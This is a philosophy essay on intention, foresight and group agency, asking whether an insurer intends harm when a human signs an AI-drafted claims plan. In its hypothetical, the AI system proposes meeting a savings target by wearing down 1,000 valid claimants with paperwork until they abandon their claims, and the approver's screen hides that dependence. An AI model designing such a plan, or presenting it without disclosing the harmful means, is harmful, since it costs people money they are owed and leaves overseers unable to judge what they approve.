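# Approving an AI's decision without intending its outcome: when is the result an intended act of the organization?

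## The question and an example

Many organizations now let an AI system work out a decision but require a human, the approver, to sign it before it takes effect. An approver may see that a proposal will hurt people and sign it anyway, without having planned or wanted the harm. Whether the organization then intended the harm depends partly on the distinction in the philosophy of action between what people aim at and what they merely expect. It also depends on whether organizations can aim at anything, which is a question in the theory of group agency.

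In a hypothetical example, an insurer's managers instruct an AI system to find at least $5 million in savings on claims. The system proposes asking claimants for extra documents. It forecasts that the requests would stop $2 million of fraud and would also wear down 1,000 people with valid claims, each owed $4,000, until they gave up. The abandoned claims would save the insurer $4 million, bringing total savings to $6 million, $1 million above the target.

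Two thirds of the forecast savings are money the insurer owes to valid claimants who give up. Without that money, the proposal saves $2 million, which is $3 million short of the $5 million target. At $4,000 a claim, at least 750 valid claimants have to give up for the insurer to reach the target.

The approver's screen shows the $6 million total and the forecast that 1,000 valid claimants will give up, but no breakdown of the total. The approver is sorry about the claimants, supposes that the savings come from catching fraud, and signs. This approver foresees that claimants will give up but does not see that the target depends on it. A sharper approver might have suspected that abandoned claims save a little, since the insurer keeps the money, but would still not have known that the proposal fails without them.

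The example is artificially simple, but its mechanism has a real counterpart. In a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, two Illinois homeowners, Huskey and Wynn, allege that algorithmic tools for predicting fraud led the company to treat Black and White claimants differently. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*, Wynn says that a roof claim took three months longer than a White neighbor's and required extra paperwork. A State Farm spokesman replied that the company is dedicated to paying what it owes promptly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* dates the suit to December 2022 and lists it as ongoing. The plaintiffs allege discrimination and do not allege a plan to make claimants give up, but their complaint does show how a fraud model could lead to more paperwork for policyholders.

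Approving a machine's work is also becoming a larger part of some people's jobs. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. In it, according to Montoro (2026), *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company states that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", so the exact share is hard to interpret, but the trend is clear enough. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic had already predicted that its staff would stop writing code and only review it, and that human review would become the bottleneck if they could not keep up. Reviewing code is very different from denying people insurance money, but in both cases someone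 with authority approves work they did not do, under pressure to approve a lot of it.

### Intended, foreseen, intentional

An intended outcome is one that someone acts in order to bring about, as an end or as a means. A foreseen side effect is an outcome that someone expects from an action but does not act in order to bring about. The approver signs to save money, so the savings are intended. The approver also expects 1,000 people to lose what the insurer owes them, and for the approver, as the case stands, that is a foreseen side effect. In the AI's proposal the same outcome works as a means, because the numbers do not reach $5 million without it. So one and the same event has one role in the plan and another in the mind of the person who signs the plan. (What it takes to act "in order to" bring something about is itself a matter on which theories of intention differ.)

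"Intentional" is a less clear word than "intended". An act is intentional if someone does it intentionally under some description, and a single act has many descriptions. With one click, the approver signs a form, approves a new set of document requests, and costs 1,000 people $4,000 each. The approver clearly does the first two intentionally, but it is harder to say whether the approver does the third intentionally.

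The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a case that bears on this question, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A worker paid to pump water into a house's cistern discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. On the encyclopedia's reading, the worker poisons the household intentionally, although the worker neither intended nor desired the harm. If that is right, it refutes what the philosopher Michael Bratman called the "Simple View", that doing something intentionally always requires an intention to do it. The point remains controversial. Defenders of the Simple View have to make one of two awkward claims, either that the worker did intend the poisoning or that the worker did not poison anyone intentionally.

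Foreseeing a result of an act does not by itself make that result intentional. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Donald Davidson, in which a man intentionally causes himself to trip. He knows he will trip, yet the tripping itself is presumably involuntary.

In the insurer's case, two accusations that sound alike need different evidence. A critic who says that the approver intentionally cost the claimants their money can point out that the forecast was on the screen and the approver signed anyway. On the encyclopedia's view of the cistern, that may be enough. A critic who says that the approver intended the claimants to lose their money has to show that the approver signed at least partly so that they would lose it, and the forecast on the screen does not show that.

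### Four ways of approving

The example so far involves one kind of approval, and changing a few details produces others. All of them are ratification, which means giving the organization's authority to a decision that someone or something else worked out.

The approver as described gives informed approval, which means knowing the outcome without adopting its role in the plan. An approver can be in this position by not knowing the breakdown, but perhaps also in other ways. Another approver might see the breakdown, think the $5 million target foolish, and sign because the fraud controls are overdue. This approver knows that the plan depends on the abandoned claims but does not seem to be relying on them.

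An approver may also approve the AI system's reasons. Suppose the system attaches a page of reasoning stating that $2 million from fraud and $4 million from abandoned valid claims together meet the target, and the approver signs both the page and the proposal. The approver has then approved the reasoning as well as the decision, including the step that requires valid claimants to give up. This approver would find it much harder to call the abandonment a side effect.

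Unread approval is the other extreme. The approver has sixty proposals in the queue, sees a green indicator beside this one, and approves it without taking in what it says. The approver never thinks of the claimants and expects nothing in particular from the proposal, except perhaps that it is in order. By the definition above, the claimants' loss is therefore not even a foreseen side effect for this person.

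An organization can also approve a decision after it has been carried out. Suppose the insurer lets the system run new measures on trial for three months and asks for a signature at the end. By then the extra requests have gone out and the 1,000 claimants have given up. The signature cannot have caused any of this, but it can confirm the decision as the insurer's and keep the requests going. Only the timing differs from approval in advance, so the approver may still sign with full knowledge of the outcome, with the decision's reasons attached, or without reading anything.

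### Four questions in one signature

People who argue about a case like this one tend to run several questions together. It helps to write them out:

1. What does the approver intend in signing?
2. Is the signature an act of the insurer?
3. Does the insurer intend that valid claimants give up?
4. Is the insurer to blame for their loss?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the next without further argument. Someone might argue that the insurer acted because the approver had authority, that it knew about the 1,000 claimants because the approver did, that it meant them to lose their money because it went ahead, and that it is therefore to blame. The conclusion about blame may well be true, even though the argument for it is incomplete.

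Whether an organization has acted is a separate question from what the signer intended, and it depends largely on the organization's rules. A clerk with a grudge against policyholders might borrow a manager's password and approve the proposal so that they will give up their claims. The clerk intends that outcome but has no authority, so under any sensible rules for what counts as the insurer's decision, the approval is not one. If an authorized manager instead approves the proposal while clicking through the queue without reading it, the manager has no attitude towards the claimants at all, but the insurer has very likely acted, because its rules required this manager's signature and the manager gave it.

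Whether an organization is to blame for a result is also a separate question from whether it intended that result. *Group Responsibility*, by the philosopher Christian List (2019), uses Philip Pettit's example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but the law found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. One can think the company blameworthy without thinking that it wanted its ship to sink. The insurer, by contrast, surely intends to stop $2 million of fraud, but no one would blame it for that.

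List proposes three conditions that anything must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be a moral agent, able to make judgments about right and wrong and to act on them. It must have the information it needs to assess its choices, or at least reasonable access to it. And it must have the freedom and control that the choice requires. The condition about information matters most in the claims case. If the insurer could have had the breakdown by asking its own system for it, then it had reasonable access, and the approver's ignorance does little to excuse the insurer. That same ignorance is a strong reason to deny that the approver intended the abandonment. One missing line on a screen can therefore count heavily on the question of intention and hardly at all on the question of blame. (Meeting the three conditions makes an entity a proper candidate for blame. It does not show that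 the entity did wrong.)

### Can an insurer intend anything?

The question about the insurer's own intention makes sense only if an insurer can have intentions. List and Pettit have argued, jointly and separately, that some organizations can. On their account, a group agent is an organized collective that pursues goals in its own right, over and above its individual members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that any intentional agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the world in line with both. An insurer seems to have all three. Its claims records and forecasts represent the world, its savings target is a goal, and it pays or refuses claims and sends letters accordingly. List accepts that one can interpret even a thermostat as meeting these conditions. Some AI systems meet them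 too, so the insurer and the system that drafted its proposal might both be agents in this minimal sense.

List defends taking such talk literally by pointing to its role in explanation. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we cannot make sense of an organization's behavior without treating it as an agent, List argues, we have a provisional justification for believing that it is one, much as the usefulness of gravity in physics justifies believing in gravity. Pedestrians on a street are not a group agent. Neither are workers on strike, even if they share certain intentions, because the agency remains with the individuals. Disagreement inside an organization does not stop it from being an agent, so the approver's private regret about the claimants does not by itself settle what the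 insurer intends.

Sceptics deny that a group is an agent over and above its members. In a 1975 passage that List quotes, Anthony Quinton called talk of group beliefs and attitudes "plainly metaphorical". He held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent, but does not extend this to a firm with offices and procedures. That reply has some force, though a sceptic could answer that procedures are also just things people do, and that treating a firm as an agent could be a convenient way to explain behavior even if no such agent exists.

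There is a parallel dispute about responsibility. Individualists hold that only human beings can bear it. Collectivists, including List, hold that an organization can sometimes bear it independently of its members. But List warns against concluding that a collective must be there to bear the remaining blame merely because individual blame falls short of the harm and this is regrettable. That conclusion appeals to many people after a disaster like the ferry's. The same caution applies to intention. If nobody at the insurer meant the claimants to give up, we can't conclude that the insurer did just because it would be convenient to say so.

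If Quinton is right, the insurer intended the abandonment only if the relevant people did, so an inquiry should examine the approver, the managers who set the target, and anyone else involved in the decision. If List and Pettit are right, the insurer might intend the abandonment even though the approver does not, but someone who claims this would still have to locate the intention in how the insurer works. Knowing that an organization has beliefs and goals is not enough to tell which of the results it expects are means and which are side effects. In the claims case, the abandonment clearly appears as a means only in a calculation that the approver never saw.

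## What a person intends when approving a plan with foreseen harm

The approver in the claims case knows that 1,000 people with valid claims will give up, regrets this, and approves the plan anyway. Philosophers have written a great deal about people in roughly this position, usually with examples about bombing. The best-known pair of examples comes from a 1987 book by Michael Bratman, which Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes at length.

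Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, so that the deaths of the children will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that his bombs will also destroy the school next to it and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot and has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Bratman thinks that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children and that Strategic Bomber does not, although Strategic Bomber knows that they will die. (Whether this makes his raid any more acceptable is a separate dispute.)

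If the same children die in both raids, the difference has to lie in how the pilots think and plan. Bratman holds that an intention plays a role in a person's planning that a mere expectation does not. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, summarizes that role as three requirements: someone who intends an outcome ought to reason about how to bring it about, avoid forming intentions that conflict with it, and try to bring it about.

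Terror Bomber, for instance, has to work out when the school will be full, but Strategic Bomber doesn't. If a relief agency offered to evacuate the children the night before, Terror Bomber would have a reason to block the evacuation, because it would ruin his plan. Strategic Bomber could gladly accept the offer and still bomb the plant in the morning. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would have to change his target, while Strategic Bomber would keep his.

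In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes a runner who intends to run a marathon and expects to wear down his sneakers by doing so. The runner also intends to get to the track by 9 a.m., so he thinks about how to get there. He does not think about how to wear down his sneakers, and he does not monitor their condition as he runs. Intention's roles in planning and monitoring are definite enough that Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, could build them into a formal theory in which an agent need not intend every foreseen side effect of what it intends.

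### Testing the approver

The approver never reasoned about how to make claimants give up, but this isn't good evidence that the approver didn't intend it. The approver didn't reason about how to stop fraud either, because the AI system had already worked out all the means, yet the approver surely intends to stop fraud. If people had to work out the means themselves to intend something, anyone who signs a prepared plan would intend almost nothing by it.

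It is better to look at what the approver would be ready to reason about if the planned means failed. Suppose the system reports after a week that the document requests are easier than it forecast, and that people with valid claims are completing them. An approver who intended those people to abandon their claims would now have a problem to solve or hand back to the system. The approver in the example has no such problem and would presumably be relieved. If the savings came in low, the approver might well tell the system to find more, but any source of savings would do.

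Conflicting plans provide a sharper test. Suppose a colleague offers to set up a phone line, at almost no cost, to help people with valid claims find their documents, and the approver agrees at once. The phone line conflicts with the plan to save $5 million, because the savings would fall to $2 million if it helped everyone with a valid claim. But Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent only given what that person believes. This approver believes that the savings come from catching fraud, so the approver can consistently plan both to save $5 million and to help every honest claimant.

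For an approver who has seen the breakdown and signs in order to reach the target, things are different. The phone line can rescue 250 people, which leaves 750 abandoned claims and savings of exactly $5 million, and one more rescue sinks the plan. An approver who agreed to the phone line on condition that it helped no more than 250 callers would be giving about as clear a sign of intention as anyone could ask for. (The test has to use a plan that would prevent the harm and leave everything else in place. Foreseen side effects also rule some plans out, since the runner cannot consistently plan to run the marathon and keep his sneakers new.)

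The remaining question is whether the approver guides their efforts toward the outcome. If only 400 people give up, the insurer saves $3.6 million, and the approver will notice that the total is low without checking how many claimants dropped out. Bratman points out that a person can also track an outcome without intending it, as a runner might if he used the wear on his sneakers as a pedometer. An approver might likewise watch the number of abandoned claims merely to confirm that the requests are going out. Bratman treats the absence of tracking as better evidence than its presence, because someone who pays no attention to an outcome probably does not intend it. That inference is weaker for the approver than for the runner, since an AI system may be tracking the outcome on the approver's behalf.

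On all three counts, the approver as described does not intend the abandonment. A critic might reply that the approver would have signed with or without the breakdown, but even if that is true, it does not settle what the approver intended. Bratman accepts that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been the only option. The two pilots had different options, but they may have been willing to do the same things. Willingness to sign a worse plan may reveal a lot about a person, but it is not part of what they intend in signing this one.

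Di Nucci raises the harder problem of explaining how the two pilots' intentions can differ if both believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy and that destroying the plant would too. They then have the same goal and the same beliefs about how to reach it. The approver as described avoids this problem, because the approver's beliefs about the savings are not the ones in the AI's calculation. But it does arise for two approvers who have both seen the breakdown, if one signs to reach the target and the other thinks the target foolish and signs because the fraud controls are overdue. Their different motives are a partial answer to Di Nucci, but their screens and signatures look the same, and it might take something like the phone line to tell them apart.

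### If nobody had given up

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, offers a simpler test. People intend an effect if it is at least part of their reason for acting, so their action at least partly fails if the effect does not occur. Duff's example is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett's action would have been no less successful if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain they would happen.

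Applied carelessly, this test implies that the approver intended the harm. If none of the 1,000 had given up, the insurer would have saved only $2 million, $3 million short of its target, which looks like failure. But the approver did not know that the target depended on those people. It would be strange for a mistake about where savings come from to give someone an intention to cost people money.

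Applying the test to the plan as the approver understands it solves this problem. On that understanding, the plan would succeed completely if the new requests saved the whole $6 million by stopping fraud and every honest claimant got paid, which the approver believes could happen. Roughley makes a similar point about a case in which Strategic Bomber destroys the plant and the enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. The deaths are then a means to victory, although they were never part of the pilot's plan. Roughley argues that it would be absurd to judge the pilot by this accident, and that "means" has to refer to what the agent took to be a means. Similarly, the savings from abandoned claims count toward the insurer's target, but the abandoned claims are not the approver's means because the approver did not take them to be a way of reaching it.

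On this reading, Duff's test distinguishes between the two approvers who have seen the breakdown. If the claimants persist, the one who signs to meet the target has failed, but the one who signs to get the overdue controls has not.

An approver may merely suspect that abandoned claims save the insurer a little. If that saving helped persuade the approver to sign, its absence would be a partial failure, and by Duff's test the approver partly intended it. If the approver only noticed the saving, they did not intend it. Even being pleased about it might not amount to intending it, as an example in Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (2015) suggests. A woman considers asking her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She realizes that her request would also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor performance, and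 she would like that too. The distraction can still be just a happy side effect for her. That seems right, though an approver who claims only to have noticed a $4 million saving deserves some suspicion.

### Intentional without being intended

The approver may still have *intentionally* cost the claimants their money, even if they did not intend to. Bratman argues that people can do something intentionally without intending it, and his argument does not depend on whether the act causes harm.

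He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to guide a missile into a target, and hitting either target earns a reward. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, because the machines shut down if he is about to hit both. He knows this, but he also knows he is likely to miss, so he tries for both. He hits target 1, in just the way he was trying to and because of his skill.

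It seems that he hit target 1 intentionally. If that required an intention to hit it, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying just as hard to hit that one. But he knew that he could not hit both, and it is irrational to have two intentions that one believes cannot both succeed. Yet it was sensible to try for both. So he did not intend to hit target 1, although he hit it intentionally. He intended something weaker, such as to try to hit each target.

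One reply is that the player intentionally hit only "one of the two targets". Bratman answers that the player aimed at each target separately and stopped because he saw that he had hit target 1 in particular. Another reply is that the reward justifies the two inconsistent intentions, but the player does not need them to get the reward, since trying is enough. Some philosophers remain unpersuaded. *Aiming and Intending* (Bumpus 2000) cites defenses of the Simple View by Fred Adams and Hugh McCann, and notes that the example has a fairly extensive literature of its own.

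If Bratman is right, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and foreseen side effects may be examples. Suppose a runner knows that he is ruining his sneakers, which are a family heirloom, as he runs. Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to, because nothing in his planning is directed at wearing them down. We call acts intentional partly to hold people responsible for them, whereas we say what people intend to explain and predict what they will do. Bratman wants to keep the first purpose from distorting the second.

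Duff reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about responsibility. On his account, people bring about an expected side effect intentionally if it gave them a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn does not normally mark the snow intentionally, but does if there was a reason to leave it unmarked. An approver who expects 1,000 people to lose $4,000 each obviously has a reason not to sign, and so costs them the money intentionally by signing. Duff would describe the approver's intention as introducing the document requests despite the fact that honest claimants will give up.

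This is open to some argument. Duff imagines an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will ruin the student's career. The examiner may insist that careers are none of an examiner's business and so deny having ruined this one intentionally. An approver whose only job is to check that proposals are lawful could say the same about the claimants. Whether we accept this depends on what we think approvers are for, not on anything in the approver's mind.

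### One signature for the whole package

The approver's screen has one button, which approves the fraud controls and the abandoned claims together. If people intend whatever they decide on, then it seems that the approver intends the abandonment after all, and that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children.

Rozeboom sets this out as a conflict between three plausible claims:

- **Rational Side Effects:** a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
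- **Holistic Decisions:** a rational person who takes an important side effect into account when deciding on an action decides to bring about the side effect too.
- **Decision-to-Intention:** people intend to do whatever they decide to do.

We have to give up at least one of these. Rozeboom thinks we should give up Rational Side Effects only as a last resort, and the philosophers he discusses all keep it.

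Gilbert Harman rejects Holistic Decisions. He thinks that a decision should be as simple as possible, because large decisions use up mental resources, and that it need only include an end and the means to it. A person can believe that a side effect will happen without making it part of the decision. On this view, an informed approver decides to send out the requests in order to save money, and merely believes that 1,000 people will give up. The approver does not decide on their loss, and so does not intend it.

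Stewart Goetz also rejects Holistic Decisions, but for a different reason. He thinks a decision includes only the features of an action that the person counts in its favor. The regretful approver counts the abandonment against the proposal, so it is not part of the decision. An approver who counts the $4 million from abandoned claims in the proposal's favor is in a worse position, since on Goetz's view a decision can include a welcome side effect.

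Rozeboom thinks both of them overlook what a decision is for. When we deliberate, we are unsettled because we are not yet willing to accept the drawbacks of any option, and a decision is supposed to settle us. He describes a father who cannot both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but he finds the choice so uncomfortable that he only predicts, rather than decides, that he will leave the child at school. According to Rozeboom, this father has not fully made up his mind. To do so, he would have to become willing to accept leaving the child there. Rozeboom calls this attitude "deliberate toleration", a phrase he takes from Hector-Neri Castañeda.

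This seems to fit the approver well. The forecast 1,000 abandoned claims depend on the approver signing, though it is easy to treat them like forecast rain, which nobody at the insurer decides. An approver who has really considered the proposal has to be willing to let the claimants lose their money, and Harman's account makes it too easy to pretend otherwise.

Bratman keeps Holistic Decisions and rejects Decision-to-Intention. He thinks people should choose between whole scenarios, because otherwise they could notice each cost, set it aside, and never weigh the costs together. But they can intend less than they choose, since a person may have standing policies that are incompatible with intending certain things. An approver with a policy of never setting out to deprive people of what they are owed could therefore choose the whole package without intending the abandonment. Rozeboom objects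 that this explanation covers only people with the right policy. Bratman's account doesn't explain why an approver without one would intend less than the whole package, even though the ordinary distinction between intention and foresight is supposed to apply to that approver too.

Rozeboom's own solution also rejects Decision-to-Intention, but it starts with deliberation, before the decision. He argues that to consider an option seriously, one has to give it a purpose, which involves a qualified intention to do the act for that purpose if one decides to do it. The woman thinking about the Fourth of July already intends to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, if she decides to ask. Once she decides, the condition is met and her intention is no longer qualified. Her decision also includes the drawbacks she has accepted, but her intention does not, because it came from the narrower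 idea of the act and its purpose.

The approver's qualified intention might be to introduce the requests in order to save $5 million, provided that the approver decides to sign. After signing, the approver intends exactly that, and has decided on the abandonment without intending it. Rozeboom also holds that people intentionally do whatever they deliberately tolerate, so his view leads to the same verdict as Duff's, that the approver intentionally costs the claimants their money but does not intend their loss.

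One step in this solution is less secure for approvers than for other people. According to Rozeboom, side effects stay out of qualified intentions because including them takes mental effort, since anyone who intended a side effect would have to keep track of the means to it. An AI system that kept track of everything would spare the approver most of that effort. The approver would still have no *reason* to include the abandonment in the intention, so the solution probably survives, but the explanation of why people leave side effects out is weaker.

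Roughley thinks that people intend the package as a whole but aim only at the part that gives them their reason for choosing it, and accept the rest. Someone who drinks a lot of gin to get drunk, knowing it may cause an awful hangover, opts for both but aims only at getting drunk. An intended outcome, as defined earlier, is one that a person aims at in Roughley's sense. The informed approver does not aim at the abandonment, so it is not an intended outcome. *Contrastive Intentions* proposes instead that people always intend one act rather than some alternative. On this view, it can sound wrong to say that the approver intends to cost people their money, but acceptable to say that the approver intends to do that rather than leave the fraud controls off for another year.

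There are several ways to sign a package without intending everything in it, but they apply to a harm only if it is a side effect for the approver. Even Harman's minimal decision includes the means to the end. If an approver has seen the breakdown and wants the $5 million, the abandoned claims are part of the means.

### How much of the harm is a means?

That approver may try to define the intention more narrowly. The proposal meets its target if the claims go unpaid, whether or not anyone is miserable or lives under a leaking roof as a result. So the approver could admit to intending that the claims lapse but insist that the suffering was a side effect.

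The problem of closeness can make the distinction between intended and foreseen harm look silly. Jonathan Bennett argued that even a terror bomber does not need civilians to die, because his plan would work just as well if they only looked dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the bomber has to produce that appearance somehow, and he does it by killing them. But Delaney admits that a case from Mark Johnston gets around this reply. The enemy's leaders sit in a fortress with screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and they will surrender when they see that this has happened. The deaths play no part in causing the surrender. Delaney falls back on Philippa Foot's idea that some effects are too close to what a person does to count as side effects. He concedes that this idea is vague and endorses it only with reservations.

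Duff tries to define more exactly when two effects are inseparable. He imagines someone who beheads a woman to test a new guillotine and claims not to have intended her death. Requiring the first effect to logically entail the second, as concealing a corpse entails that nobody buries it, may be too strict a test. The guillotine's owner quite obviously intended to kill, but it is less obvious that beheading logically entails death. Duff then suggests that effects are inseparable if the first cannot occur without the second, though he says he is not certain about this either.

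The claims case is easier than these in one respect, because the insurer's saving on a valid claim and the claimant's going unpaid are the same event. The insurer saves $4,000 by not paying the $4,000 it owes. An approver who intends that saving therefore cannot treat the non-payment as a separate effect.

Hardship afterwards is different, because a relative or a charity might make up the money, and a rich claimant might hardly miss it. Bennett later proposed, without much enthusiasm, that two effects are close enough if an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to have one without the other. An ordinary person can conceive of an unpaid claimant who gets by, so hardship is probably a foreseen side effect even for the approver who aims at the target.

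According to the forecast, the requests for paperwork wear claimants down until they give up. Claimants have to find the paperwork tiresome enough to stop, so some frustration is a means by which the insurer reaches its target. The plan does not require the hardship that comes later, which may well be worse.

The approver might also offer the weak defense that the validity of the claims is irrelevant to the savings, since a lapsed claim saves the same amount whether it was honest or not. In Duff's treatment of circumstances, a man who takes Ian's umbrella just to keep dry does not take it *because* it is Ian's, but if he knows whose it is, we can say that he intends to take it despite its being Ian's. The approver likewise intends these claims to lapse despite their being valid.

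Whether there is one effect or two sometimes depends on how we define the harm. Duff discusses Steane, a man trapped in Germany with his family at the start of the Second World War, who made radio broadcasts for the Germans under threat. A British court convicted him of acting "with intent to assist the enemy", but an appeal court overturned the conviction. Steane could say that assisting the enemy was a side effect of saving his family if assisting means improving the enemy's chances, but not if broadcasting for the enemy already counts as assisting it. Similarly, the approver who wants to meet the target intends to harm claimants if withholding what someone is owed is itself a harm, but may not if harm means hardship.

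Delaney warns against "backsolving", which is deciding how bad the conduct was and then assigning an intention to match, because the intention is then no longer evidence for the moral verdict. Tuna fishermen find tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them, cast their nets over the dolphins, and often kill them. Delaney thinks one can reasonably say that the fishermen intend to catch and kill the dolphins, even though they would much prefer not to, though he accepts that others will disagree. An insurer's document requests that catch honest claimants along with fraudsters may look similar, but the insurer does not use the honest claimants to find the fraudsters, as the fishermen use the dolphins to find tuna. An approver who believes that the savings come from stopping fraud is therefore not using the honest claimants as a means to those savings.

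### Signing the reasons as well

Now suppose the approver also reads the system's page of reasoning, in which abandoned claims make up the shortfall, accepts it, and signs on that basis. The abandonment is now part of how the approver intends to reach the target, rather than a side effect they tolerate for the sake of the plan.

The tests now give the opposite result. If only 600 people give up, the insurer saves $4.4 million, and the approver has a problem that 150 more abandoned claims would solve. A phone line for honest claimants would now threaten the plan. If nobody gives up, the action fails by the approver's own standard. In Rozeboom's terms, the approver was considering whether to send out the requests *so that valid claims would lapse and the insurer would reach its target*, so the lapse was part of the qualified intention from the start.

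The approver may regret the harm. Regret is some evidence that a person did not seek a harm for its own sake, but it is no evidence against their having used it as a means. Terror Bomber could also be sorry, and could wish there were another way to win the war. As Delaney observes, people quite often say that they intend to do something but do not want to do it.

A more interesting defense relies on another of Bratman's examples. A skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot knows that he has to stop on his left foot, but he need not intend to stop on it. He plans only in as much detail as his skills require, and his body takes care of the rest. An approver might say that abandoned claims are a detail of this kind, and that the approver planned only to save money while the system worked out how. This defense is somewhat plausible for an approver who glanced at the breakdown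 and left the rest to the system, and delegation to capable AI systems could make it common. It is much less plausible for someone who accepted the page of reasoning. In that reasoning, the abandoned claims raise the savings from an inadequate $2 million to an adequate $6 million, and the approver signed because the total was adequate.

A signature on the page is still only evidence that the approver accepted the reasoning. Someone might sign because the rules require a signature on every attachment, but write in the margin that the target is foolish and that the fraud controls are the only reason to go ahead. This approver has not adopted the abandonment as a means. How fully a person must endorse someone else's plan before it becomes their own is a further question.

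## Whether endorsing another's plan makes it one's own

People often act on motives they would rather not have. A smoker who has sworn off cigarettes lights one anyway and feels defeated by the craving. The craving is the smoker's in the sense that nobody else has it, but since the 1970s philosophers have tried to say what more it takes for a motive to be a person's own. Many of their answers involve some kind of endorsement. If endorsement can make a craving one's own, perhaps it can also make a plan written by an AI system one's own.

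### Owning a motive

In a 1971 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt thought that owning a motive requires something stronger, a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads one to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a motive he has not made his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is no more able to resist it, but he is happy to act on it, so Frankfurt counts it as his own.

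The approver in the claims case wants to save the insurer money and presumably has no objection to acting on that desire, so on Frankfurt's account the desire is the approver's own. But the approver has no desire that the 1,000 claimants give up, and people can't endorse a desire they don't have, so the account doesn't apply to that outcome. It applies more readily if an approver has seen the breakdown and signs to reach the $5 million target because a bonus depends on it. An approver who is ashamed of being moved by the bonus resembles the unwilling addict, and one who is content to be moved by it resembles the willing addict.

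A second-order volition is only another desire, though, and it isn't obvious why it should count as the person's own position any more than the craving does. The addict might also have a third-order desire to stop being so strict about his cravings. In 1992 Frankfurt proposed that the series can end when people are satisfied with their attitudes, meaning that they have no tendency to change them. This satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than another desire, so it doesn't start the problem again. Frankfurt adds that the absence has to come from a person's understanding and evaluation of their own state. Bratman worried that someone might lack restlessness merely because they were depressed or exhausted. An approver near the end of a long queue may likewise have no inclination to reconsider anything, which is poor evidence that they endorse what they sign.

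Gary Watson argued in 1975, against Frankfurt, that people's own standpoint consists of their judgments about what is worth doing, and that a motive is theirs when it agrees with those judgments. He gives the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. However strong the urge is, she sees no reason to act on it. Similarly, an approver who thinks that insurers should always pay what they owe, but signs anyway to reach the target, would be acting on a motive that conflicts with their values. Watson later conceded, however, that people sometimes fully embrace a fun or thrilling activity that they do not judge best. Some people find hitting a target thrilling, so an approver's sincere belief in paying claims does not show that the motive is not their own.

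Bratman's answer builds on his theory of planning. He uses the term "self-governing policy" for a standing commitment about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Someone with a bad temper, for example, might have a policy of giving no weight to the desire for revenge. Bratman thinks such policies can represent where a person stands because they hold the person's plans together over time, as long as the person has no conflicting self-governing policy. A policy need not follow from a value judgment, since two people can agree about the value of work and family and still decide to give them different weights.

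An approver whose policy is never to count unpaid valid claims as savings would see from the breakdown a proposal that saves $2 million, while one whose policy is to count every lapsed claim, however it lapsed, would see one that saves $6 million. Bratman's account seems the most useful to an investigator, because a policy should show up across hundreds of signatures, whereas satisfaction can be hard to detect in any of them.

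### A plan from outside

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman discuss motives a person already has. The AI system's plan is not one of the approver's motives, so it is unclear whether these philosophers' accounts apply to it.

There is a decent case that endorsing another's plan makes it one's own. A patient who follows a physiotherapist's exercises and believes in them is carrying out their own plan by any ordinary standard, even though someone else devised it. Frankfurt insisted that how a person came by a motive is irrelevant to whether they have made it theirs. People get most of their values and policies from parents, colleagues and books. If an addict can own a craving that a chemical produced, it would be odd to rule out owning a plan merely because software produced it.

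But the addict's craving pushes him towards the drug whether or not he endorses it, and his endorsement settles only whether he sides with the craving. A plan on a screen gives the approver no such push, so endorsement would have to supply the motive as well as ratify it, and often it doesn't. A football fan can study the manager's plan for Saturday and endorse every substitution in it without intending to substitute anyone.

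The fan has no power to carry out the plan, of course, and the approver does. But power doesn't close the gap either. Imagine a town planning officer who admires a developer's scheme, including its idea of driving out the corner shops so that rents will rise, and who grants permission because the drains are adequate. The officer has endorsed the scheme and made it possible but has not acted *in order to* drive anyone out. (One may still think very badly of the officer.)

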